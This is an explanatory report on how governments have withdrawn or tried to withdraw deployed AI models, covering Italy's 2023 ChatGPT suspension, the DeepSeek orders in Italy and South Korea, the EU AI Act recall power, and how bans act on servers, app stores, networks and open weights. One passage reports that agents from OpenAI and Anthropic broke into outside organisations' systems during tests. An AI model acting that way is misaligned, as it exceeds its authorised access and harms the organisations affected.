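# When regulators withdrew deployed AI models: ChatGPT in Italy, the DeepSeek bans and what they show about enforcement

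## What does it take to withdraw an AI model that people already use?

Withdrawing an AI model means ending or restricting access to a model or service that people already use. Several governments have done this, or tried to. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), issued an order that led OpenAI to shut off its chatbot ChatGPT in Italy. In early 2025 the Garante and its South Korean counterpart, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), acted against the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some governments also barred DeepSeek from official phones and computers. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make the American company Anthropic take its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Whether a government can enforce such an order is separate from whether it should give one.

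Proposals to slow AI down often concern future training, but some target models already released. Hilary Sutcliffe, writing for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, called for a product recall of large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, and suggested the hashtag #LLMrecallnow. In a more measured open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil-society groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked for full enforcement of Europe's AI rules, up to and including removal of models from the market. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by US Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would forbid both developing and deploying superintelligent AI. Its definition covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which on a loose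 reading could include models already on sale.

Others doubt that pulling a released model achieves much. After the June order against Anthropic, Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that an export control "only works on something that lives in one place". The article noted that in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyber-attack in two of ten tries and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three. It also noted that within days of the order, two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, released comparable models for anyone to use.

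The test results support this argument less than the Chinese releases do, because GPT-5.5 also runs on an American company's servers and the US government could have it switched off in the same way. The Chinese models are out of reach of a US order, but Transformer conceded that nobody had shown them to equal Mythos, and that a control can gain some time. An order to switch off Mythos could succeed completely even if someone else still offered similar abilities. Those alternatives are a reason to doubt the benefit of the order, but they have little bearing on whether it can be carried out, which depends on how the model reaches its users.

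### Weights, hosted services and open-weight models

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training adjusted until the model produced useful output. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

Most people never download a model's weights. They use a hosted service, meaning a model that runs on a company's servers and that users reach through a website, an app or a programming interface (a channel through which other software sends requests). The user's text goes to the server and the reply comes back, while the weights stay with the company. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models this way.

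An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published for anyone to download. People who have downloaded them can keep running the model without an account, the developer's permission or an internet connection. Some companies, such as DeepSeek, publish weights and also run a chatbot on their own servers. "Banning DeepSeek" can therefore mean banning the chatbot or banning the weights, and an order that ends the chatbot service may not affect the weights.

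### The points at which an order can act

A government can intervene at several points between the developer and the user. The point it chooses determines who has to obey and what keeps working afterwards.

The most effective place to intervene in a hosted service is the developer's own servers. This requires compliance from the developer or from the company whose data centre it rents. The technical step is small, since the servers only have to stop answering requests for that model. Developers also have their own reasons to want to be able to halt a system quickly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for AI systems that behave dangerously. For now, its staff pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. This procedure is meant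 for a misbehaving system inside the company, and withdrawing a public service raises additional commercial problems, but the developer controls the system in both cases.

Shutting a model down at the servers ends the service everywhere. A national authority usually wants less than that, so the company uses geoblocking, which means refusing connections that appear to come from a given country. Every device on the internet connects from a numerical address, and the company's servers look it up in a commercial database that lists the country to which each address probably belongs. The company can also check the country of a user's phone number or payment card. A virtual private network (VPN) defeats the address check by relaying the user's traffic through a computer in another country, so the servers receive that computer's address instead of the user's. A phone-number check takes more effort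 to get around. Geoblocking therefore stops people who make no effort to evade it, and how many do make the effort has to be measured case by case.

Copies of a model may keep running even after its developer shuts it down completely, if the developer has licensed it to cloud companies that serve it from their own data centres. The withdrawal order, or the developer's contracts, must cover those copies too. Businesses that have built the model into their products lose it, but they can prepare. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), advised software developers to design their products so that they can change models through configuration. Firms that do this mainly have to switch to a rival model when they lose one.

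An order can also require Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores in the country concerned. Both companies have staff and revenue in most countries, so they have reason to comply even if they disagree with the order. Removal slows the arrival of new users but does little about existing ones, because the model runs on the developer's servers. Copies already installed keep working as long as the servers respond to them and the old version remains compatible. The website also stays available in any browser, and Android users can install the app from a file obtained outside the store.

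If the developer is abroad and will not cooperate, a government may then order internet providers in the country to stop their customers from reaching the service. The easiest method uses the domain name system, the directory that translates a web address into a numerical one. The provider's directory stops returning an answer for the blocked name, but users can get past this by choosing another directory in their device's settings. Blocking the numerical address is harder to evade, but it often blocks unrelated sites that share the address. A VPN gets around both methods, and neither blocks the same model when it is offered on another company's website under another name.

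When a ban is enforced on users' devices, whoever controls the device must comply. An employer can use management software to delete an app from every work phone and prevent anyone from reinstalling it, and can block the website on the office network. This works well without the developer's help, but it covers only the employer's devices and network. Staff can still open the chatbot on their own phones. Extending this kind of ban to the whole population would mean inspecting private citizens' devices.

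A model is hardest to withdraw once its weights have been published. A government can order the developer to stop offering the file, order hosting sites such as Hugging Face to take it down, and act against companies in its territory that run the model as a service. None of this deletes copies that people have already downloaded and can copy again. The government would need an order for every holder, and no list of holders exists. However, the largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so most of those who run them at full size are firms with specialised hardware or rented data-centre capacity. These firms are easier to find than individuals with laptops and have more to lose by disobeying. This does not help the government with smaller models or compressed versions of large ones, which individuals can run at home.

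### Privacy law, export control and a government's own equipment

No law specifically about AI was behind the cases from 2023 to mid-2026. Governments used powers that they already had for other purposes.

The Italian orders rest on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the handling, or "processing", of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Article 58(2)(f) lets a data protection authority limit processing temporarily or permanently, or ban it outright. A chatbot cannot reply to people without processing their account details and whatever they type about themselves, so a company that must stop processing the data of people in Italy has little choice but to stop serving them. The order can have this effect without mentioning the model's abilities or telling the company to close anything. A company that ignores it risks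 a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not those people pay, or monitor their behaviour there. Even when the law applies, an authority may be unable to make the company obey, and it has few means of collecting a fine from a firm with no office, staff or assets in Europe.

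Which authority may act depends on where the company is based. If the company has its main establishment in an EU country, that country's authority becomes the lead authority and takes charge of cross-border cases. Other authorities must normally work through it, although Article 66 allows them to adopt urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months. If the company has no establishment in the EU, there is no lead authority and each national authority may proceed against it alone, as the Garante did against both OpenAI and DeepSeek. Any single country may therefore order such a company to stop, even though these companies are the hardest for Europe to coerce. A company that opens a European headquarters, say in Ireland, mostly avoids separate action by each national authority, but it then has an office and assets that an authority can reach.

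Export control works differently, through orders that forbid a company to supply a product to foreign persons or countries without a licence. Governments designed these rules for weapons and for technology with military uses. US rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A company that sells a hosted chatbot to the public seldom knows its customers' nationality, so an order that formally covers only foreigners can push it into closing the service to everybody. Export control is most effective against a domestic company, because the government can act against its managers and bank accounts.

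A government needs the least legal authority when it bans a product from its own equipment. A government-device ban prohibits public bodies or their staff from installing or using a product on official devices. The government imposes the ban as owner and employer, and the developer has no part in carrying it out.

### The recall power in the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has also had a power that lawmakers designed for AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, exercises it through its AI Office. The power covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products.

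According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission "may request" three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". The first two are steps to comply with the Act's basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation, and measures to reduce risk if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a risk on a European scale. The Commission may also request that the provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the finished products that contain models. Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall takes a system out of service, or disables it, for customers who already have it. Article 93 applies both terms to models without defining them again.

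A request from the Commission is in effect binding, because Article 101 makes failure to comply with a requested measure a ground for a fine. Cornelißen gave the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission cannot switch off a model itself, so the provider has to carry out the recall. A provider that has published its weights could stop distributing them but could not retrieve the copies already downloaded.

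Officials and lawyers describe recall as a last resort. On 11 September 2026, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), a Commission spokesman said that it could recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen reported from the news agency AFP. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), wrote of "serious cases". Neither limit is in Article 93, which requires a serious and substantiated concern only for risk-reduction measures and allows a recall whenever it is necessary and appropriate. The restraint comes from the European Commission's policy, set out in its published answers about the Act, of using technical compliance dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserving the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Article 93 also allows a structured dialogue before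 any request, in which a provider of one of the riskiest models can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding, closing the matter.

Wilson Sonsini noted that some models have a transitional period before they must meet the Act's duties. Under Article 111 of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

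There is no public record of the Commission using Article 93 by early December 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published before the enforcement date, ranked the office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government had claimed over advanced AI. So far the Commission has relied on the mildest of these, the power to request documents and information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The next step up would be an evaluation, which could involve access to the model through a programming interface and to source code, according to the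 European Commission's *Article 92* page.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face more than requests for information. During tests in the summer of 2026, agents from both companies broke into the systems of outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers doubt the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing. Even if the Act applied, a recall would be an odd remedy, because it would take a model away from European customers while the company could go on testing the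 same model in its own laboratory.

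## How did Italy get ChatGPT switched off in 2023, and what brought it back?

The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop handling the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI, not the Garante, then closed ChatGPT to Italian users. The service returned four weeks later, on 28 April 2023, after OpenAI had added notices, request forms and an age check.

### The leak and the urgent order

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no office in the European Union. By March 2023 the service had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that ended its investigation. On 20 March a bug in open-source software let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. OpenAI fixed the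 bug the same day. On 23 March it reported the leak to the Irish data protection authority, expecting that office to pass the news on. It did not notify the Garante, which opened an inquiry based on press reports.

Ten days after the leak, on 30 March, the Garante (2023) issued urgent order no. 112. The chairman adopted it alone, under a rule that lets him act when there is no time to convene the authority's board, which must then ratify the measure. The order limited OpenAI's processing of personal data under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR on four grounds, which did not include the leak. OpenAI had not told users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it was doing with the data. It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models. ChatGPT gave out false information about people. And OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms reserved the service for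 people aged 13 and over.

The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. Disobeying it could bring a GDPR fine and, under Italy's data protection code, three months to two years in prison. Italy would have had trouble imposing either penalty on a company in San Francisco, but OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March and evidently meant to do business in Europe, which probably discouraged it from defying the order. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reported that OpenAI blocked users in Italy and told the Garante it was willing to cooperate. The block was in place by 1 April. The order applied only to OpenAI, so internet providers had no part in carrying it out.

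The geoblocking fell short of the order in one respect. The Garante had limited the processing of personal data of everyone in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT but whose details OpenAI had gathered from the web for training. Blocking users in Italy did nothing about that data, and a user in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Milan.

### The nine conditions

On 11 April, in order no. 114, the Garante offered to suspend the limitation if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by 30 April. According to the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 12 April, the service could return only once OpenAI had met those seven. The other two had later deadlines, so ChatGPT could return to Italy before OpenAI had met them.

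| What the Garante required | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining the use of personal data for training, addressed to non-users as well as users | 30 April | Published one in its privacy policy and help centre |
| 2. Let people in Italy, including non-users, object to the use of data about them obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added a form for people in Europe |
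| 3. Let people have false information about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests by email and form, while still researching correction |
| 4. Show the notice before registration, and to existing users when they first return | 30 April | Added links and a pop-up window |
| 5. Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
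| 6. Let users object to training on their own data, if the basis is legitimate interest | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Ask all users in Italy their age and exclude those who declare themselves under 18 | 30 April | Excluded under-13s, but admitted those aged 13 to 17 who confirmed parental consent |
| 8. Submit a plan for genuine age verification, then introduce it | Plan by 31 May, system by 30 September | Sent a list of options on 31 May and named a contractor on 29 September |
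| 9. Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed an interview and two newspaper advertisements without prior agreement |

On 28 April, OpenAI wrote to the Garante that it had met the first seven conditions. ChatGPT was accessible again the same day, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026).

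Most of the nine conditions concerned the website around the model, and none expressly required a change to the model itself. The fifth concerned OpenAI's legal justification for using personal data. The GDPR requires a company to have one of a fixed set of grounds for this, and one of them, "legitimate interest", lets it use data for its own purposes unless people's rights outweigh them. The objection forms could keep someone's data out of future training but did not change the existing model's weights.

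Only the third condition might have required changing the model itself. Correcting what a chatbot tells people about a person is technically difficult, because it does not look facts up in a table that an engineer can edit. In November 2023, almost seven months after the service returned, OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected errors where it could, for instance by fine-tuning (a further round of training that alters the weights), and otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. The Garante concluded in 2024 that accuracy, one of its four reasons for switching ChatGPT off, was far from resolved. *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI*, an academic article on the case, attributes a "flawed regulatory endeavour" to the authorities' failure to recognise what is distinctive about the technology. This criticism seems fair on accuracy, but it has less force against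 the demands for a notice and an age check, which OpenAI could meet without changing the model.

OpenAI complied least fully with the two conditions that fell due after ChatGPT's return. For age verification it hired Yoti, a British-based service that could estimate a user's age from a selfie or check an identity document. OpenAI named Yoti one day before the system was due, and by 20 November it was reporting changes after a short trial. The information campaign went worse. On 15 May OpenAI counted as compliance an interview with its chief technology officer in *La Repubblica*, advertisements in that paper and *La Stampa*, a web page and a planned video. Three days later the Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it, and it later found that OpenAI had disobeyed the order. The Garante had reserved the right to take further urgent measures, but it did not have ChatGPT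 switched off again and instead punished the breach with a fine almost eighteen months later.

The suspension nevertheless had practical results. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the Garante with forcing OpenAI to introduce a privacy notice, a training opt-out and age verification within weeks. This slightly overstates the Garante's influence, because age verification took months and OpenAI told the Garante that it had created an online opt-out form in February 2023, before the order. But the new form was available across Europe, so the order had effects beyond Italy.

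### What Italian users did without ChatGPT

The order covered only ChatGPT, and other products built on OpenAI's technology stayed available. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) note in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* that the ban did not affect GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant developed by GitHub and OpenAI. Programmers, the group researchers have studied most closely, could therefore lose ChatGPT and still have a tool that did some of the same work.

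The most dramatic figure about the ban, a 50 per cent fall in the output of Italian programmers, comes from an April 2023 preprint by the same two economists, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). They studied over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' activity after the ban with the change among users in Austria and France over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected all three countries.

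The 50 per cent refers to software releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install. Users who listed an employer or other organisation had an average 2.4 per cent chance of publishing a release on a given day, and the ban lowered this by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. About 960 of the Italians in the sample listed an organisation, so the drop amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release on each of the two business days the estimate covers. There was no significant effect over the next three business days. There was also none at any point among users without an organisation or in the broader measures of activity.

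The 2024 paper supersedes the preprint and uses a much larger sample of over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. This time the economists found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, although Italian users closed fewer "issues", the entries used to track bugs and requests. Less experienced users, those who had opened their GitHub accounts in 2017 or later, became more productive without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing productive work on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 23 per cent, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The increase in productive work is only weakly significant after the economists correct for testing many outcomes, but the increase in accepted changes remains significant. They suggest that ChatGPT in early 2023 may have distracted beginners or given them faulty code whose errors they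 could not easily recognise.

Some Italians bypassed the block or tried to. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that on 3 April, the first working day after the block began, the share of Google searches concerning VPNs was 52.2 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Google scales these figures within each country, so this does not mean that half of Italians searched for a VPN. The effect faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed or had given up.

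The economists also examined Tor, a free network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several computers. Over the week, about 9 per cent more Italians connected through Tor "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for websites to recognise and block. The number using ordinary Tor relays hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with people trying to reach a service that was blocking them, but few people use Tor, so its figures cannot show how many of the 1.8 million users kept their access.

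All this evidence comes from a very short period. The 2024 comparison of output covers only the four working days from 3 to 6 April, because the economists excluded the Easter break, which began on Good Friday, 7 April. They had no daily figures for actual VPN use. They also note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices and networks, so evasion may have been easier at home than in the office.

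Research on financial analysts suggests that the block reduced AI use at work. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, applied measures designed to detect AI-written text to analysts' reports. During the ban, analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Such detectors make mistakes about individual texts, but the comparison relies only on a difference between the two groups. This is better evidence than the search data that the geoblocking changed what people did, although it concerns one profession with employers who care about compliance.

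*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier working paper by the same team, found that Italian firms with greater exposure to the technology underperformed less exposed firms by around 9 per cent during the ban. This figure compares two groups of companies, so it does not measure the ban's effect on Italian business as a whole. It also seems very large for the temporary loss of one chatbot. Investors may have been reacting to the prospect of a longer ban or to something else that affected the same firms.

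### The fine and the Court of Rome

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. It opened proceedings against OpenAI on 26 January 2024 and on 2 November fined the company €15 million, about 1.6 per cent of its 2023 turnover. Of that, €9 million was for the missing legal basis, inadequate notices and lack of age checks, €320,000 was for failing to report the leak, and €5.68 million was for the mishandled information campaign. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign. It forwarded the complaint about inaccurate answers to the Irish regulator, which had by then become OpenAI's lead authority.

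OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI supply a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority, and did not examine the rest. The judge therefore did not decide whether OpenAI broke the GDPR. The judgment also does not affect the 2023 suspension, because OpenAI had challenged only the fine and the campaign order.

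The dispute was over whether the Garante could still decide the case after 15 February 2024, when the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EU. The GDPR does not specify what happens to a pending case when a company acquires such an establishment. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities coordinate, under which pending cases move to the new lead authority unless another authority has already taken a final decision. The Garante had begun its case lawfully in January 2024 but had not finished it by 15 February, so in the court's view it should have sent the file to the Irish authority.

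The Garante had argued that this rule applied only to continuing infringements, and that the ones it had fined had ended before Ireland took charge. The judge rejected the distinction because the Board had written that its opinion "mainly" concerned continuing infringements, which does not exclude finished ones. The distinction would also require an authority to decide part of the case, whether the infringement had ended, before anyone knew if it was competent to hear the case. Other national authorities with open cases against OpenAI had already transferred their files.

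In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, object that the court took competence away from Italy without showing that Ireland had acquired it. They argue that a lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no such establishment when the infringements took place. There may now be no authority that can punish those infringements. A company could exploit this by launching without a European office, waiting until investigations are well advanced, and then opening one before the first fine. They suggest the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

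ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) is less concerned and presumes that the Irish authority will take up the substance. The Board's opinion supports this view, since a transfer makes little sense if the recipient cannot act on the file. But the unreported leak is a strong example for Christakis and Monga. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out that the 72-hour deadline for reporting it passed before OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary. It is hard to see what Irish activity that infringement could relate to.

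In June 2026, PPC Land wrote that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation. Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists no appeal as of November 2026. The only final decision by a European authority on the launch of ChatGPT currently has no legal force.

### What a national authority could order now

The judgment weakens regulators' power to fine more than their power to issue emergency orders. Order no. 112 took effect on receipt. At the time, OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU, and each national authority could act alone. An authority could still issue such an order against a company with no recognised EU establishment.

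The Garante would normally have to go through the lead authority in Ireland to act against OpenAI today. It could avoid this by using the three-month urgency procedure in Article 66 of the GDPR, which the Tribunale di Roma expressly listed among the exceptions to the lead authority's competence. An authority that uses the procedure must give its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the Board and the European Commission, and it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision if it wants longer-lasting measures. ADVANT Nctm warns that this is "not a standard recourse". The Garante would have to justify the urgency, which may be harder for a service that has been running for years than for a new one.

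Three months would have been enough in 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable for four weeks. That period would have covered every deadline except the one for introducing age verification, on 30 September. But a company could wait for the three months to end unless the Board intervened.

If a company without a European establishment opens one while an emergency order is in force, the court's reasoning implies that the case would pass to the new lead authority, because the order is provisional. The court did not decide whether the order would then lapse or stay in force until the new authority replaced it.

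## Did the action against DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea stop people using it?

The action mostly did not stop people using DeepSeek. The Garante ordered the company in January 2025 to stop handling the personal data of people in Italy, but the chatbot was still answering Italian officials that December. In South Korea, the company halted new downloads of its app for ten weeks, but the website and installed apps kept working. The PIPC got DeepSeek to change how it handled Korean users' data, while the Garante failed to get similar changes for users in Italy.

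### Three days in January 2025

People in Italy had been able to use DeepSeek's chatbot on the web since November 2023, and the company released an app worldwide on 15 January 2025, according to a later decision by Italy's competition authority, the AGCM (2025). The Garante took an interest only after the app's release. At the end of January the consumer organisation Altroconsumo complained to the Garante, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. On 28 January the Garante sent questions to the two companies behind the service, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing. It announced this in a press release, *IA* (2025), and warned of a possible risk to the data of millions of people in Italy. The companies had 20 days to explain what data they collected, where they got it and on what legal basis they used it.

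The companies replied the next day. According to the Garante's subsequent order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that the GDPR did not apply to them, and that they had removed the app from the Italian stores.

On 30 January the Garante confirmed that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores and that the code on DeepSeek's website that led to them no longer worked. But the website was open. New registrations were difficult because of what DeepSeek called large-scale malicious attacks, while existing users could log in as usual. The Garante concluded that the companies were plainly offering a service to people in Italy and that the GDPR therefore applied to them.

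The Garante issued its order the same day. It found that DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data, that the company kept the data in China without the required safeguards, and that it had no representative in the EU. It also treated the company's thin reply as a failure to cooperate. Under Article 58(2)(f), the provision it had used against OpenAI, it imposed a "definitive" limitation on the processing of data about people in Italy. In practice, "definitive" meant that the order had no end date, even though this was an urgent measure taken before the investigation was complete and the Garante reserved the right to decide further. The Garante also set no conditions for a return, whereas in 2023 it had given OpenAI a list within two weeks.

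The press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), announced that the Garante "blocks DeepSeek", but under the order the website would stay open to Italians unless DeepSeek itself closed it.

### Why the website stayed open

The order was to take effect on receipt, so the Garante asked the Italian embassy in Beijing to deliver it. The embassy passed it to the Chinese foreign ministry but warned that it could not guarantee that the Chinese authorities would deliver it or confirm delivery. The Garante's annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), says that the companies' behaviour showed that they had received the order. They corresponded with the Garante, complied in part by removing the app from Italian stores, and said that it was technically impossible to block access from Italy.

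It looks doubtful that DeepSeek partially complied with the order by removing its app, because the Garante recorded in the order that the app was already gone. DeepSeek had removed it after receiving the Garante's questions. On this evidence, the order changed nothing that an Italian user would have noticed.

DeepSeek's technical excuse is also hard to accept. Later in 2025 the company promised the AGCM that it would show its terms of use in Italian whenever it detected an Italian internet address. Geoblocking uses the same check, but refuses access instead of showing a translation. DeepSeek may have meant that some users can get around any such block, but that was also true of OpenAI's block.

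The Garante threatened the same penalties for disobedience as in 2023, a GDPR fine and prosecution under Article 170 of Italy's data protection code. It mentions neither in its annual report's account of the case. A fine would have been hard to collect, since DeepSeek told the AGCM that it had no offices outside China. The criminal penalty is weak because prosecutors can act only if an injured person files a complaint. In September 2025 the Garante asked Parliament and the government to let prosecutors act on their own initiative again, because its orders depend largely on the threat of prison to deter violations.

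That left Italy's internet providers. The Garante wrote to AIIP, an association of providers, to point out DeepSeek's breach, as Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, an article for the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. It did not ask the providers to block the site, because no Italian law allowed it to. AIIP said it was open to dialogue but blocked nothing. A block by AIIP's members would still have left much of the country connected, since the large operators TIM, WindTre and Fastweb do not belong to it. The letter was sent between February and mid-August 2025. Longo put it a month before his article, and the article predates 11 September, when the Garante made an appeal to Parliament that he described as still under consideration.

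Italian law does require providers to block sites for other reasons, including illegal betting and copyright infringement. The communications regulator AGCOM can have pirated football streams cut off in real time. In its September appeal, the Garante asked for a power, modelled on AGCOM's, to block services that break data protection law, even when the company behind them is abroad.

There is no sign that the Garante has received a power to block websites. In July 2026 it gave its opinion on a draft decree setting out the powers of Italy's AI authorities, in *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026). Its summary of the draft mentions no blocking power for the Garante, and it did not request one. The draft does give the national cybersecurity agency, ACN, the powers in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, including the power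 to have access to a website restricted as a last resort against a serious risk. If the decree passes in that form, Italy may gain a way to block a dangerous AI product. However, ACN would hold that power, rather than the Garante, which acted against DeepSeek, and a deficient privacy policy would probably not qualify as a serious risk.

### Terms from a second authority

While the Garante was looking for a way to block DeepSeek, the AGCM was negotiating the terms on which the company served Italians. On 2 April 2025 the AGCM opened a case over DeepSeek's failure to warn users properly about "hallucinations", answers in which a chatbot presents false or invented information as fact. DeepSeek's only general warning was the line "AI-generated, for reference only", which appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian.

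This time DeepSeek took part in the proceedings. It asked to see the file, attended a hearing and offered commitments, which it revised twice. On 16 December 2025 the AGCM made them binding and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek agreed to display a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, another on the registration page and a third inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also agreed to work on reducing hallucinations in its models and to translate its terms of use, the first time it had adapted its site for a single country. If it breaks these commitments, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million and, for repeated breaches, suspend its business for up to 30 days.

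The two measures are hard to reconcile. A warning on the registration page is useful only if Italians can register, and DeepSeek cannot register them without processing their data, which the Garante had ordered it not to do. The AGCM does not discuss this conflict in its decision. It describes the removal of the app as voluntary and never mentions the Garante's order. The decision also contains the best evidence that the order had failed. On 10 December 2025, AGCM officials used the chatbot themselves, asking it how it was and to explain Pythagoras's theorem, and recorded the replies.

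They ran this test because of a dispute with AGCOM, whose help the Garante had hoped for. AGCOM maintained that DeepSeek worked as a search engine and so fell under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCOM enforces in Italy. The AGCM answered that a chatbot is not searching when it replies from what it learned in training. The classification matters because the Digital Services Act was the Garante's most likely way to get DeepSeek blocked without a new law.

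The Italian warnings were in place by 30 April 2026, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026), which also announced similar commitments from the French company Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI. The difference in what the two Italian authorities wanted helps explain why DeepSeek was ready to cooperate with the AGCM but not the Garante. The AGCM asked for a few lines of text and a translation, while the Garante wanted DeepSeek to give up its Italian users and offered nothing in return.

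*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in June 2025 by the consumer advice centre ECC-Net Italia, appears to be wrong in saying that DeepSeek's service was reinstated after the company took corrective measures and made commitments on data protection. The Garante's annual report says that DeepSeek obeyed its order only in part, and mentions neither such commitments nor a lifting of the order. The same chapter records that the Garante suspended its 2023 order against another chatbot, so it would probably have mentioned a suspension of the DeepSeek order too. The Garante's summary for the press, *Relazione sull'attività 2025*, issued in July 2026, also lists the DeepSeek order without mentioning any later development. And since the website had never closed, there was little to reinstate. ECC-Net Italia may have confused DeepSeek with ChatGPT.

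Because DeepSeek has no lead authority in the EU, the Greek, Austrian and French authorities have since opened their own investigations. They share information through a task force that the European Data Protection Board set up for ChatGPT and widened in February 2025 to cover other generative AI. It is unclear how many Italians still use DeepSeek. The AGCM asked the company for the number, but the AGCM's published decision does not give one.

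### South Korea's ten-week suspension

The PIPC began much as the Garante had, by sending DeepSeek written questions on 31 January 2025, but DeepSeek responded differently. It appointed a representative in South Korea on 10 February, and four days later it conceded that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law when it launched. The PIPC advised the company to suspend the service while it fixed the problems. DeepSeek withdrew the app from the Korean stores on the evening of 15 February.

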